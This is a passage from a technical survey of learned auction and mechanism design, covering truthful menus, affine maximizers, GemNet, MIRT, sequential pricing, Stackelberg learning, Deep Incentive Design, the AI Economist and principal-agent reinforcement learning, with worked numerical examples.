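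In the more informative test, Kong and colleagues changed the features directly, multiplying one at a time by 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 and letting the rest of the network compute the outcome. For 165 of the 512 features, the chosen outcome moved steadily in the predicted direction. They then searched for the best lies again at each setting. Strengthening a feature raised measured regret for 26 of these 165, lowered it for 17, and had no statistically clear effect for the other 122.

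The two features with the strongest effects either increased the bidder's utility or reduced the share of their value that they paid. Doubling them raised regret by 0.033 and 0.030, possibly because these features lower the price for a bidder who is clearly going to win, which lets a bidder profit from a report that triggers the lower price. Someone testing the auction could start by looking for such reports.

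Kong and colleagues also compared a single-item version with Myerson's theory of optimal auctions. In this theory, a bidder whose value $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\bar v$ has a virtual value of $2v-\bar v$. The seller should sell to the bidder with the higher virtual value, and keep the item if both are negative. For example, if the bidders' maximum values are 1 and 0.6, the seller keeps the item when the first bids below 0.5 and the second bids below 0.3.

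One feature was almost inactive in this no-sale region. Its AUC was 0.96: in a random pair of auctions, one with a sale under the theoretical rule and one without, the feature was more active in the first about 96% of the time. Removing the feature moved the allocation slightly further from the theoretical rule, and doubling it moved the allocation slightly closer. The network had therefore learned something close to a reserve price without any instruction. This match is less surprising because the feature is described as tracking revenue, and an auction without a sale brings in almost none.

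None of these tests proves that bidders do best by reporting honestly. The regret figures again come from a search, repeated three times from 20 random lies each time. The search took 200 steps and changed each bid by about 0.001 per step, so it could move a bid only about 0.2 from its starting point. With five items, the regions around all 60 starting points cover at most about 60% of the possible reports, so the search may be unable to reach the most profitable lie.

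The features also describe an approximate copy of the auction. The copy's payments differ from the original's by 0.0005 on average, which is negligible for revenue but about as large as the regret that a careful test needs to detect. If strengthening a feature lowers regret, that shows how to improve the auction, but the unedited auction may still allow profitable lies that involve no labeled feature. Certifying the unedited network would require bounding the gain from every possible lie, which Curry and colleagues could do only for much smaller auctions.

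## Mechanisms that are truthful by construction

RegretNet and its successors start from a very broad set of auctions and push bidders' gains from lying towards zero. A designer can instead search only among rules under which nobody can gain by lying. Every setting of the weights then gives a truthful mechanism, so training needs no incentive penalty and doesn't have to find the best lie or differentiate the gain from it. But the best mechanism may fall outside the chosen class or take a lot of computation to reach.

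### One buyer and a menu

Suppose a seller offers one buyer either of two items for 0.67, or both for 0.86. The buyer reports a value for each item, and the seller's program picks the option that is best for a buyer with those values. A buyer with values of 0.8 and 0.3 would gain 0.13 from the first item alone and 0.24 from both, so the program sells both items.

The proof that honesty is optimal takes a few lines. Let option $k$ give the buyer each item with the probabilities $x_k$ at a price of $p_k$. After a report of $v'$, the program picks the option $k(v')$ with the highest $v'\cdot x_k-p_k$. For a buyer whose true values are $v$,

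$$v\cdot x_{k(v')}-p_{k(v')}\;\le\;\max_k\,(v\cdot x_k-p_k).$$

The right-hand side is what the buyer gets by reporting $v$. A false report can't do better, because it can only select another option from the same menu, and the truthful report already selects the best one for the buyer. If the menu also includes receiving nothing and paying nothing, an honest buyer never loses by taking part.

With one buyer, any truthful mechanism can be replaced by a menu of outcomes and prices. The seller lists every outcome the mechanism can produce, with its price, and the buyer chooses the option they would have received by reporting their type truthfully, because no other report would have gotten them a better one.

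RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, learns the menu directly. The network computes the buyer's utility as

$$u(v)=\max\Big\{0,\;\max_j\,(w_j\cdot v-p_j)\Big\},$$

where each $w_j$ is a list of probabilities and $p_j$ is a price. The weights of the network are therefore the menu itself. Choosing the best option is a discrete step, which causes the same gradient problem as the posted price. During training, RochetNet therefore replaces the choice with a softmax over the options' utilities, but the finished auction uses the exact maximum. Errors in the approximation can cost the seller revenue, but they cannot give the buyer a reason to lie.

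With 1,000 options, RochetNet earned 0.550 for two items worth 0 to 1 each, which matches the known optimum to three decimal places. For one item worth 4 to 16 and another worth 4 to 7, it earned 9.779, and the optimum is 9.781. Each run took less than ten minutes. The optimal menu for the first setting has only four options, including buying nothing, but Curry and colleagues report that many spare options help during training.

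In *Computer-aided mechanism design*, Shen, Tang and Zuo (2018) developed a similar method, now known as MenuNet. One network produces the menu, and a buyer network works out which option a buyer would choose at each point on a grid of values. The program weights these choices by their probabilities to calculate revenue. The grid grows exponentially with the number of items, but because the buyer network is separate, a seller with enough data could replace the perfectly rational buyer with a model of how real customers choose.

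Shen and colleagues also used the network to discover new theorems. In one setting with two items, each worth between 0 and 1, they limited the menu to three options, including buying nothing. The network learned to sell the first item for about 2/3 or both for about 5/6, but never the second item alone, even though the items' values had the same distribution. Shen and colleagues then proved that this menu is optimal among three-option menus, with revenue of 0.5463. The best three-option menu that treats the items alike sells only the pair and earns 0.5443, while the best menu of any length earns 0.5492.

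### Affine maximizer auctions

With several players, the usual starting point is the VCG mechanism, which maximizes total welfare and charges each player for the loss their presence causes the others. In the two-driver routing app, each driver would pay a toll equal to the extra travel time they cause the other. If both drivers are going to the market, the one who gets the motorway pays a toll worth 10 minutes, because the other driver needs 30 minutes instead of 20. Counting the toll as time, an honest market driver now spends 30 minutes on either road. Falsely reporting "airport" would also bring the total to 30 minutes, so the driver no longer gains five minutes by lying. If the other driver is going to the airport, the same lie brings the total to 60 minutes instead of 30. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, as long as drivers take the roads they are assigned.

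An affine maximizer auction adds parameters that the seller can tune. It has a list of allocations $A_1,\dots,A_K$, a positive weight $w_i$ for each bidder and a boost $\lambda_k$ for each allocation. It chooses the allocation $k^*$ with the highest score,

$$S(k)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(A_k)+\lambda_k,$$

and charges bidder $i$

$$p_i=\frac{1}{w_i}\Big[\max_k S_{-i}(k)-S_{-i}(k^*)\Big],$$

where $S_{-i}$ leaves out bidder $i$'s own value. Subtracting this payment from the bidder's true value for the chosen allocation gives a utility of

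$$\frac{1}{w_i}\Big[S(k^*)-\max_k S_{-i}(k)\Big],$$

with bidder $i$'s true value in $S(k^*)$. The bidder cannot influence the last term, and an honest report makes the auction maximize the first. Honesty is therefore optimal for any weights and boosts.

For one item, the boosts can act as reserve prices. Suppose the boost is −0.5 for selling to bidder 1, −0.3 for selling to bidder 2 and 0 for keeping the item, and both weights are 1. If the bidders' values are 0.9 and 0.5, the scores are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so bidder 1 wins and pays 0.7. These settings give the optimal auction for the earlier example, where the bidders' maximum values were 1 and 0.6. For several items, networks such as AMenuNet learn the weights, the boosts and a list of allocations that can include lotteries.

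This class does not include every truthful auction. Under Roberts' theorem, affine maximizers are the only dominant-strategy mechanisms when there are at least three outcomes and players can place any value on any of them. Curry and colleagues point out that most auctions do not meet these conditions, since bidders would have to care, for example, about which items their rivals receive.

*Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case where the restriction matters. Two bidders' values for one item always add up to 1, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller can work out either bidder's value from the other's bid, so it can charge the winner their full value and earn 0.75 on average. This requires the winner's payment to fall as the other bidder's bid rises, but in an affine maximizer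 without lotteries, a higher rival bid can never reduce the winner's payment. A second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5, which is an affine maximizer, earns only 0.5 here.

Sun and colleagues' solution is to charge each bidder an additional fee that depends only on the others' bids. Bidders cannot change their own fees by lying, so honesty remains optimal. Ideally, the fee equals the lowest utility the bidder could have, given the others' values. In a second-price auction for the same item, if bidder 2 bids 0.3, bidder 1's value must be 0.7. Bidder 1 would gain 0.4 by winning at a price of 0.3, and a fee of 0.4 would take all of that gain.

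The weakness of this design is that bidders owe the fee even if they lose, so a network that sets it too high can leave an honest bidder worse off for participating. Training penalizes such losses, which the program can calculate from honest bids without searching over possible lies. Bidders who would still be worse off can withdraw, receiving and paying nothing. This replaces each bidder's utility $u$ with $\max(u,0)$, so any report that maximized $u$ remains optimal.

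In a test with two bidders, five items and strong negative correlation, adding the fees raised the affine maximizer's average revenue from 1.88 to 2.27, after accounting for withdrawals. With five bidders, five items and weaker correlation, the fees raised it only from 1.024 to 1.033. Dominant-strategy truthfulness ensures only that no bidder gains by lying alone, and Sun and colleagues warn that the fees may encourage collusion, since bidders could lower each other's fees by changing their own bids.

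### GemNet's separate menus

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) extends RochetNet to several bidders without limiting it to affine maximizers. For each bidder, a network takes only the other bidders' reports as input and produces a menu of bundles and prices. The auction then gives each bidder the option that is best according to their report. The proof for one buyer applies to each bidder separately, because their own report cannot change their menu. Menus of this kind can represent every dominant-strategy auction, so a large enough network could learn the best one.

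Two bidders may choose the same item, and the seller can't resolve this conflict just by scaling back their shares. Bidder 1's report affects bidder 2's menu and therefore bidder 2's choice. If the seller scaled back the shares, that choice would affect how much bidder 1 receives, so bidder 1 could gain by lying.

During training, GemNet penalizes over-allocating items, which makes these conflicts rare. After training, it raises prices so that no bidder prefers an option that conflicts with what the others choose. Suppose bidder 2 takes item 1, while bidder 1 values items 1 and 2 at 0.6 and 0.7 and can buy both for 0.9 or item 2 alone for 0.5. Bidder 1 would gain 0.4 from buying both and 0.2 from buying item 2, so the price of the pair must rise by more than 0.2. That higher price applies whatever bidder 1 reports, as long as bidder 2's bids stay the same, even in cases where bidder 2 would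 not have taken item 1. Raising prices too far could therefore reduce the seller's revenue.

An integer program finds the smallest total price change. It holds the others' bids fixed and considers a grid of values $v_i$ for bidder $i$. At every grid point, it requires

$$\max_{k\ \text{compatible}}\big[v_i\cdot x_k-p_k-\Delta_k\big]\;\ge\;v_i\cdot x_{k'}-p_{k'}-\Delta_{k'}+s$$

for every conflicting option $k'$, where $\Delta_k$ is the change in the price of option $k$. Binary variables identify the best compatible option. The margin $s$ covers values between the grid points. Wang and colleagues limit how quickly the network's output can change with its input, so they can calculate a margin large enough to prevent any choice from changing before the next grid point takes over. A similar margin on the allocation probabilities prevents overselling between grid points. A solution always exists,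 because the program can make everything so expensive that the bidder prefers to buy nothing.

With two bidders, two items and 100 values per item, the basic method needs 10,000 integer programs that take an average of 2.7 hours each, or about three years if they run one at a time. Wang and colleagues skip cases without conflicts, keep most choices that already work and ignore options that nobody would buy. They also use a coarser grid where the network's output changes slowly. These changes leave 3,527 programs that take about a second each, or roughly an hour altogether. But the number of programs still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. Sun and colleagues left GemNet out of their comparison because it was too complicated to implement for several bidders.

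The table compares GemNet's revenue with that of AMenuNet and the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer.

| Setting | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer | Regret found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 2.28 | 2.31 | 2.44 | 0.001 |
| 3 bidders, 2 items, mostly low values | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.003 |
| 2 bidders, 10 items, each bidder wants one | 1.291 | 1.429 | 1.432 | 0.005 |

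For two bidders and two items, the paper gives GemNet's revenue as 0.878 in one place and 0.898 in another. Both figures are above AMenuNet's 0.863 and below RegretNet's 0.908. RegretNet's higher revenue does not show that a better truthful auction exists, because bidders in RegretNet's auction can still gain by lying.

### Letting a policy choose the candidates

Reinforcement learning can also work within a class of truthful mechanisms. *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) uses it to arrange ads and ordinary posts in a social media feed. An ad for outdoor equipment may get more clicks below a friend's post about hiking. If a higher bid moved the ad up the feed and away from that post, the advertiser might do better by bidding less than a click is worth to them.

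VCG would solve this problem if the platform could find the feed with the highest welfare. In the main experiment, each feed contains 18 posts and six of ten ads, so there are about $10^{26}$ possible feeds, too many to check one by one. With an approximate search, the proof that advertisers do best by reporting honestly would no longer hold, because an advertiser might gain from a lie that led the search to a better feed.

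MIRT generates a short list of feeds without using the bids. It then uses the bids to choose the best feed on the list and calculates VCG payments as if no other feeds existed. This is in effect an affine maximizer with equal weights, with the value of the ordinary posts as the boost. Truthful bidding is optimal because the auction finds the exact maximum on the list and no advertiser can influence which feeds are on it.

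A transformer trained with reinforcement learning builds each feed one item at a time. In training, it generates a list of 32 feeds, and the program draws eight random sets of bids. The program finds the feed on the list with the highest welfare for each set of bids, and the reward is the average of those eight welfare values. The policy therefore gets credit for feeds that suit different bids, but not for near-copies of one good feed. The program generates eight lists for each user and makes the choices that produced a list more likely if its reward is above the average of the other seven. This is a form of REINFORCE, so the program doesn't need to differentiate the auction.

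These are the results for simulated users, with the advertisers' total payments in the last column.

| Method | Welfare | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 random feeds | 27.2 | 2.05 |
| Best of 32 feeds from a simple ranking rule | 30.7 | 1.44 |
| MIRT, 32 feeds | 32.1 | 2.23 |
| MIRT, 256 feeds | 32.5 | 2.76 |
| CGA | 31.1 | 3.26 |
| NGA | 31.1 | 2.50 |

CGA and NGA are earlier feed generators that Elahi and colleagues adapted to this setting. Their training penalizes gains from lying, but advertisers could still increase their utility by up to about 10% by misreporting. MIRT also beat a search that used the bids to build a single good feed, whose welfare was 32.2, so generating the list without the bids seems to sacrifice little welfare here. MIRT brings in less money than CGA, but that comparison assumes CGA's advertisers bid honestly even though they have a reason not to.

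### Approaching buyers one at a time

A sequential price mechanism offers the remaining items to one buyer at a time at set prices, without collecting any reports. Each buyer takes whatever they like best, pays and has no further part in the process. In *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms*, Brero, Eden and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to decide which buyer to approach next and what prices to offer.

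Choosing honestly is easy because buyers don't have to plan ahead or think about anybody else's strategy. They also don't need to trust the seller to use a report only as announced. This also simplifies training, because the program can simulate buyers who take their favorite option instead of searching for profitable deviations.

The policy faces a partially observed decision process, a reinforcement learning problem where the agent observes only part of the state. The state includes the buyers' values, who has bought what, and which buyers and items remain. The policy cannot observe the values, but it learns something about them from what buyers purchase. It receives a reward only at the end, equal to the final welfare, the revenue or the lowest value any buyer received.

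Brero and colleagues use small examples to show why the offers should vary. Suppose two buyers each value one item at 1 or 3 with equal probability. Offering it to the first buyer for 2 and, if he refuses, to the second for free always gives it to a buyer with the highest value, so average welfare is 2.5. With a single price for both buyers, average welfare is at most 2.25. With two identical items and three such buyers, later prices should also depend on earlier sales. If the first buyer refuses to pay 2, the other two should each get an item for free. If the first buyer accepts, the second should also be offered an item for 2, and the third should get it for free if the second refuses. Average welfare is then 4.75, compared with at most 4.5 if each buyer's price is fixed in advance.

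What the policy must remember depends on the goal and on whether buyers' values are correlated. If values are independent and the goal is welfare or revenue, a list of the remaining buyers and items is enough. If values are correlated, a refusal suggests that other buyers' values are low too, so the policy needs to know who bought what. It may also need this history when the goal is fairness, even if values are independent. Suppose the lowest value received among the remaining buyers will be 5 or 1 under one plan and 10 or 0 under another, with equal probability. If an earlier buyer received only 2, the first plan gives a higher expected minimum across all buyers, 1.5 instead of 1. If every earlier buyer received at least 20, the second plan is better, with an expected minimum of 5 instead of 3.

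Brero and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes can handle both the discrete choice of a buyer and the continuous choice of prices. In tests with 20 buyers, five identical items and correlated values, policies given past sales and prices achieved much higher welfare than the best fixed prices. In theory, a deterministic policy doesn't need a record of past prices, because past sales determine them, but including the record made learning faster. Brero and colleagues ran each experiment with six random seeds and plotted only the best three, so their curves may overstate how well a typical run performs.

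This simplicity can reduce welfare because the seller never compares the buyers' values directly. If two buyers' values for one item are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best sequence of prices achieves an average welfare of 0.625, while a second-price auction achieves 0.667. Curry and colleagues mention later work that uses deep reinforcement learning to offer each buyer a menu of bundles instead of a price for each item.

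### VCG for decisions over time

VCG also extends to problems like ReMBo's, in which players report their types once and a policy then acts over many steps. If $V_j^\pi$ is player $j$'s value function under policy $\pi$, the designer chooses the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest total and charges player $i$

$$p_i=\max_\pi\sum_{j\ne i}V_j^\pi-\sum_{j\ne i}V_j^{\pi^*}.$$

The proof for affine maximizers still applies when policies replace allocations. Adding weights and boosts gives a dynamic affine maximizer, a class that Curry and colleagues list among recent extensions of learned auctions. Unlike ReMBo, such a mechanism collects payments and controls the players' actions. A driver who could ignore the assigned road might still gain by lying and then taking another road, unless the toll depended on the road taken.

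The computation is heavy. With ten drivers, the designer needs eleven optimal policies for every type profile, one for the whole group and one for each group of nine. If reinforcement learning finds only approximately optimal policies, the guarantee of honesty becomes approximate too. A designer could restore the exact guarantee as MIRT does, by fixing a list of policies before seeing the reports and then finding exactly which policy on that list is best.

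If the designer doesn't know how the environment works, it must also learn the value functions from experience. The payments make this harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. To set one driver's toll, the designer has to know how well the other drivers would do under the best policy for a city without that driver. The app would normally never use that policy, so the designer has to spend some rounds exploring.

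A simple calculation shows how much exploration is worthwhile. Suppose the designer explores for $N$ of $T$ rounds, after which its estimates are wrong by about $1/\sqrt N$. Ignoring constants, the total loss is

$$N+\frac{T}{\sqrt N},$$

which is smallest when $N$ is proportional to $T^{2/3}$. The total loss then also grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, this means exploring for roughly 10,000 and losing an average of about 0.02 per round. The estimates behind the tolls would still be wrong by about 0.01, which could let drivers gain a similar amount by lying. Halving the average loss takes eight times as many rounds.

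## Designing for players who learn or settle into equilibrium

When a mechanism makes honesty optimal, its designer knows in advance what the players will do. Other designers have to predict how players will respond to the rules, either by working out an equilibrium or by simulating how the players learn. For example, a government sets income tax rates without asking people how much they dislike work, and people then decide how much to earn. Firms that write contracts and websites that choose which sellers to display face the same problem.

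### Leaders and followers

Economists call this a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to some rules, and the followers then respond to them. If $\theta$ stands for the rules, $x$ for the followers' behavior and $L$ for the leader's loss, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;L\big(\theta,x^*(\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x^*(\theta)\in\mathrm{Eq}(G_\theta),$$

where $\mathrm{Eq}(G_\theta)$ is the set of equilibria of the game that the rules create. The gradient has two parts:

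$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\frac{dx^*}{d\theta}.$$

The envelope theorem does not remove the second part here, because the leader cares about the response itself.

A toll on the earlier pair of roads shows how much this part matters. One road always takes an hour, and the other, a shortcut, takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers who use it. With many drivers and no toll, everybody takes the shortcut and needs an hour, although an even split would average 45 minutes. With a toll worth $\theta$ hours on the shortcut, drivers switch until $x+\theta=1$, so $x^*=1-\theta$ and the best toll is worth half an hour. But the average travel time, $x^2+1-x$, depends on the toll only through $x$, so a designer who held the traffic fixed would calculate a slope of zero and never charge a toll.

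**Implicit differentiation** gets the missing term from an equation that holds in equilibrium, $F(x^*,\theta)=0$. In the example $F=1-\theta-x$, the time a driver saves by taking the shortcut. Since $F$ must remain zero when $\theta$ changes,

$$\frac{dx^*}{d\theta}=-\Big[\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\Big]^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}.$$

Both derivatives on the right are −1 here, so the result is −1. Raising the toll by 0.01 therefore moves 1% of the drivers to the other road.

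**Unrolling** simulates the players' learning and differentiates through every step of it. If players adjust by $x_{k+1}=x_k+\eta F(x_k,\theta)$, then

$$\frac{dx_{k+1}}{d\theta}=\Big(I+\eta\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\Big)\frac{dx_k}{d\theta}+\eta\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the derivative is −0.65 after 10 steps and −0.995 after 50. Stopping early can lead the designer to a worse toll. If everyone starts on the shortcut and the designer minimizes travel time after 10 steps, the designer will choose a toll of 0.77. Once drivers finish adapting, only 23% use the shortcut, and the average journey takes 49 minutes instead of 45.

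Thoma and colleagues point out that both methods rely on the game having a single Nash equilibrium, in which players choose their actions independently. Many games have several, and changing the rules can make some of them disappear. In the earlier Stag Hunt, players get 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.6 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 0.7. Suppose the designer adds a bonus $b$ for hunting stag. Both players hunting stag is always an equilibrium, and both hunting hare is one until $b$ reaches 0.6. Below 0.6 there is also a third, in which each player hunts stag with probability $(0.6-b)/0.9$. Implicit differentiation shows how the probability of hunting stag changes with $b$. The slope is zero at the first two equilibria and −1.1 at the third, so a designer who happened to compute the third would conclude that a bonus for hunting stag discourages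 it.

The computation is heavy even when the equilibrium is unique. Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general. Implicit differentiation then requires inverting a matrix that grows with the square of the game's size, and unrolling requires storing the whole learning process in memory.

### Deep Incentive Design

Deep Incentive Design, by Thoma and colleagues, replaces Nash equilibria with correlated ones. In a correlated equilibrium, players receive recommendations that may be correlated, and no player gains by deviating after hearing its own recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deciding to deviate before hearing its recommendation, which is an easier condition to meet. Thoma and colleagues allow a gain of up to $\varepsilon=0.01$ in both cases.

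These conditions are linear in the probabilities $\sigma(a)$ of the action profiles, so the set of equilibria is convex. From this set they choose the most random member, the one with the highest entropy:

$$\sigma^*=\arg\max_{\sigma\in\varepsilon\text{-Eq}(G_\theta)}\;-\sum_a\sigma(a)\ln\sigma(a).$$

There is exactly one. As long as $\varepsilon$ is positive, it also has a derivative with respect to the payoffs almost everywhere. Calculating that derivative exactly would mean differentiating through an optimization problem at every update, so a network trained beforehand predicts $\sigma^*$ instead. Training the designer's own network, called the mechanism generator, then works like this:

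1. The generator takes a description of a problem and returns payments or taxes.
2. The program adds these to the players' payoffs.
3. The predictor, whose weights no longer change, returns the equilibrium of the new game.
4. The program computes the designer's loss and sends the gradient back through the predictor to the generator.

A single generator handles every two-player game with 2 to 16 actions per player, so a designer doesn't need to retrain for a new problem of the same kind.

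One test was on contracts, where a principal sees an outcome but not who caused it. The principal can promise each agent a nonnegative payment that depends on the outcome. Thoma and colleagues drew random costs, outcomes and values, trained the generator, and measured how much the contracts raised the principal's average payoff compared with offering none. They did this twice, once with the predictor's equilibrium and once with an exact solver's.

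| Equilibrium | Gain according to the predictor | Gain according to the solver | Gain after local search, according to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

For correlated equilibria, four fifths of the predicted gain was not real. According to the predictor, 79% of the contracts left the principal no worse off, but according to the solver, only 52% did. The last column shows that there were much better contracts nearby. The predictor also overestimated the gain in a scheduling task, where taxes meant to spread jobs across machines reduced finishing time by 0.096 instead of the predicted 0.339.

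Thoma and colleagues suspect that the generator exploits the predictor's errors. This is to be expected, because gradient descent moves the generator towards games the predictor rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Contracts are especially vulnerable because the principal does best by offering the smallest payment the agent will accept. Suppose an agent will do a job worth 3 to the principal for a payment of at least 1, but the predictor puts the threshold at 0.95. The generator learns to offer 0.95 for an apparent profit of 2.05, the agent refuses, and the principal gets nothing. If the predictor had overestimated the threshold by 0.05 instead, the principal would have lost only 0.05. Thoma and colleagues suggest continuing to train the predictor on the games the generator produces, but they have not tried it.

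Even with an exact solver, real players may not choose the most random equilibrium. Thoma and colleagues reasonably argue for using it because it lies away from the edges of the set of equilibria, so it is never the most optimistic forecast of the principal's payoff. But it can respond oddly to incentives. In the Stag Hunt above, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium has both players hunting stag about 35% of the time without a bonus and 25% with a bonus of 0.15, so a designer who followed that gradient would withhold the bonus.

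### Putting the followers' learning inside the leader's environment

Reinforcement learning does not require a derivative of the equilibrium, and the followers' response does not even have to be an equilibrium. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022; extended by them in October 2026) treats the followers' learning as part of the leader's environment. Each training episode has two phases.

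1. In the response phase, a learning algorithm for the followers repeatedly asks what the leader would do in various situations, and adapts to the answers. The leader receives no reward.
2. In the reward phase, the followers' policies are fixed, everyone plays the game once, and the leader collects its reward.

The leader must act the same way in both phases. If its policy could depend on the phase, the leader could behave generously while the followers were learning and exploit them afterwards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore allow the policy to depend only on the history of the game itself. They prove that the best policy of this kind is also the best commitment against followers who learn by the chosen algorithm.

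The leader also has to learn from the first phase, even though it receives no reward then. An update that used only the second phase would treat the followers' behavior as fixed, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that such an update can move the leader's policy in the wrong direction on average.

They applied the method to an extension of the sequential price mechanisms that Brero and colleagues had trained. Suppose one buyer values an item at 0.2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise at 1, and a second values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. With offers alone, the seller does best by offering the item to the second buyer for 0.2 and, after a refusal, giving it to the first. The item goes to the wrong buyer only when the values are 1 and 0.4, and average welfare is 0.38. If each buyer can first send one of two messages, the seller can reach 0.44, the highest possible. The messages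 have no fixed meaning, so simulated buyers learn which one benefits them, and the seller's policy learns how to respond. All 25 training runs reached 0.44.

With three to six possible values per buyer, the learned mechanisms also beat the best offers without messages, by 0.03 to 0.06 on average. These figures use the best point in each run. The simulated buyers stop learning once none could gain more than 0.05 on a normalized scale by always sending a different message, and that tolerance is about as large as the improvement.

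A second application shows why it can matter that followers learn instead of jumping to an equilibrium. Two sellers on a website set prices by Q-learning, which can lead them to keep prices high without any agreement. The website sees their prices but not their costs, and decides which sellers to display. The learned rules produced an average consumer surplus of 0.697, which is 8.4% more than the best fixed price cap, although five of the 25 runs did worse than the cap. A simple hand-written rule beat that average with 0.736, but the best learned rules reached 0.755. When costs were low, one of these led to the same pair of low prices as the hand-written rule, but in all 25 tests instead of 20, because it changed what the sellers earned while they were still experimenting. It is not known whether this advantage would hold with a different pricing algorithm.

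Retraining the followers in every episode is slow, so for a trading game built on the video game *Space Invaders*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained one follower in advance against many possible leaders. The follower queries a new leader's prices at five points and uses them to respond without further training. This approach has the same weakness as Deep Incentive Design, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that an optimized leader may exploit errors in the simulated followers and fail with real ones.

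### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to train a tax planner and the taxpayers together, all of them neural networks. In a simulated world, the taxpayers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. They differ in skill, which determines how much they earn from each house, and their reward rises with money and falls with work. The planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is shared out equally.

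Training the planner and the taxpayers at the same time is unstable because the tax changes while the taxpayers are adapting to it. A taxpayer who works inefficiently and is heavily taxed may also learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced the utility penalty for work, then the taxes. The planner set nearly random rates at first, so the taxpayers had learned to respond to many tax schedules before it began to optimize.

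The economist Emmanuel Saez's formula calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to tax. In a one-step economy with 100 workers, the learned tax and its welfare closely matched those of the formula. But in the world of house-builders, with four taxpayers, the learned tax raised a weighted average of their utilities by 8% over Saez's formula, and the product of equality and productivity by 12%. With ten taxpayers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

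The formula falls short there because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on the most skilled builder makes that builder buy less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the poorest gatherers lose income even though they earn far too little to be in that tax bracket. A standard estimate from the simulated data puts elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the best value in their comparison, so a poor elasticity estimate does not explain why the formula did worse.

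The taxpayers also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. If the rate were 60% on the first 100 coins and 20% above that, someone who earned 100 in each of two years would pay 120 in tax. Earning all 200 in one year would reduce the tax to 80. The learned tax still outperformed the taxes it was compared with, despite this avoidance.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the ranking of the taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out, such as emigrating. Because the taxpayers and the tax-setter learn together, the taxpayers' final behavior is also not guaranteed to be a best response to the final tax. Zheng and colleagues say their policies are not ready for real economies.

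### Contracts that change with the state

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), a principal offers an agent a new contract in every state of a decision process. The agent sees the contract and acts. The principal sees only the outcome and pays what the contract specifies for it, then the process moves to the next state.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent can work at a cost of 0.8 and succeed 90% of the time, or do nothing and succeed 10% of the time. Success is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If the principal pays $b$ for success, the agent will work when $0.9b-0.8\ge0.1b$, so the principal has to offer 1. Its average profit is then 0.5, compared with 0.16 if it offers nothing.

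For longer processes, their algorithm alternates between two ordinary reinforcement learning problems. It finds the agent's best policy for the current contracts, then the principal's best contracts given how the agent responds, and repeats. If the process lasts $T$ steps, this takes at most $T+1$ rounds, because each round settles one more step, working backward from the final one. The result is subgame perfect, so the principal never offers a contract that it would want to withdraw later.

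A principal that can bind itself might earn more. Suppose the example lasts two steps, and the principal announces that it will offer no second contract if the first one fails. The agent now risks losing the 0.1 it expects to gain from a second contract, so a first payment of 0.9 is enough. The principal's total profit rises from 1 to about 1.06. But after a failure the principal would rather offer the second contract, so the threat works only if the principal cannot withdraw it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the leader make such commitments, while Ivanov and colleagues rule them out.

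The thin margin that makes the Deep Incentive Design contracts fail is also a problem when the agent's behavior has to be learned, because a payment of exactly 1 leaves the agent indifferent. Ivanov and colleagues address this with a small extra payment, which they call nudging, though their experiments mostly worked well without it. They also test a trained principal with agents whose training it did not control. In the Coin Game, two agents on a grid collect red and blue coins, and coins of an agent's own color are worth five times as much to it as the others. Both agents do best if each leaves the other's coins alone. The learned payments approximately achieved this, while a simpler hand-written scheme with the same total budget produced significantly lower welfare.

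### Mechanisms tested on people

All of these followers are programs. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work that involves people, much of it done by the same researchers at Google DeepMind. The main study, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), trained a mechanism to win votes.

Four people play ten rounds of an investment game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number, at most 10. They can keep their coins or put them into a fund, which grows by 60%, and a mechanism then divides the fund among them. If it divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of every coin they contribute, and contributions decline. If it returns 1.6 times what each player put in, everyone has a reason to contribute, but the rich player stays far ahead. A third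 rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player contributed. If one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and all contribute everything, each receives 6.4 coins, so the rich player loses 3.6.

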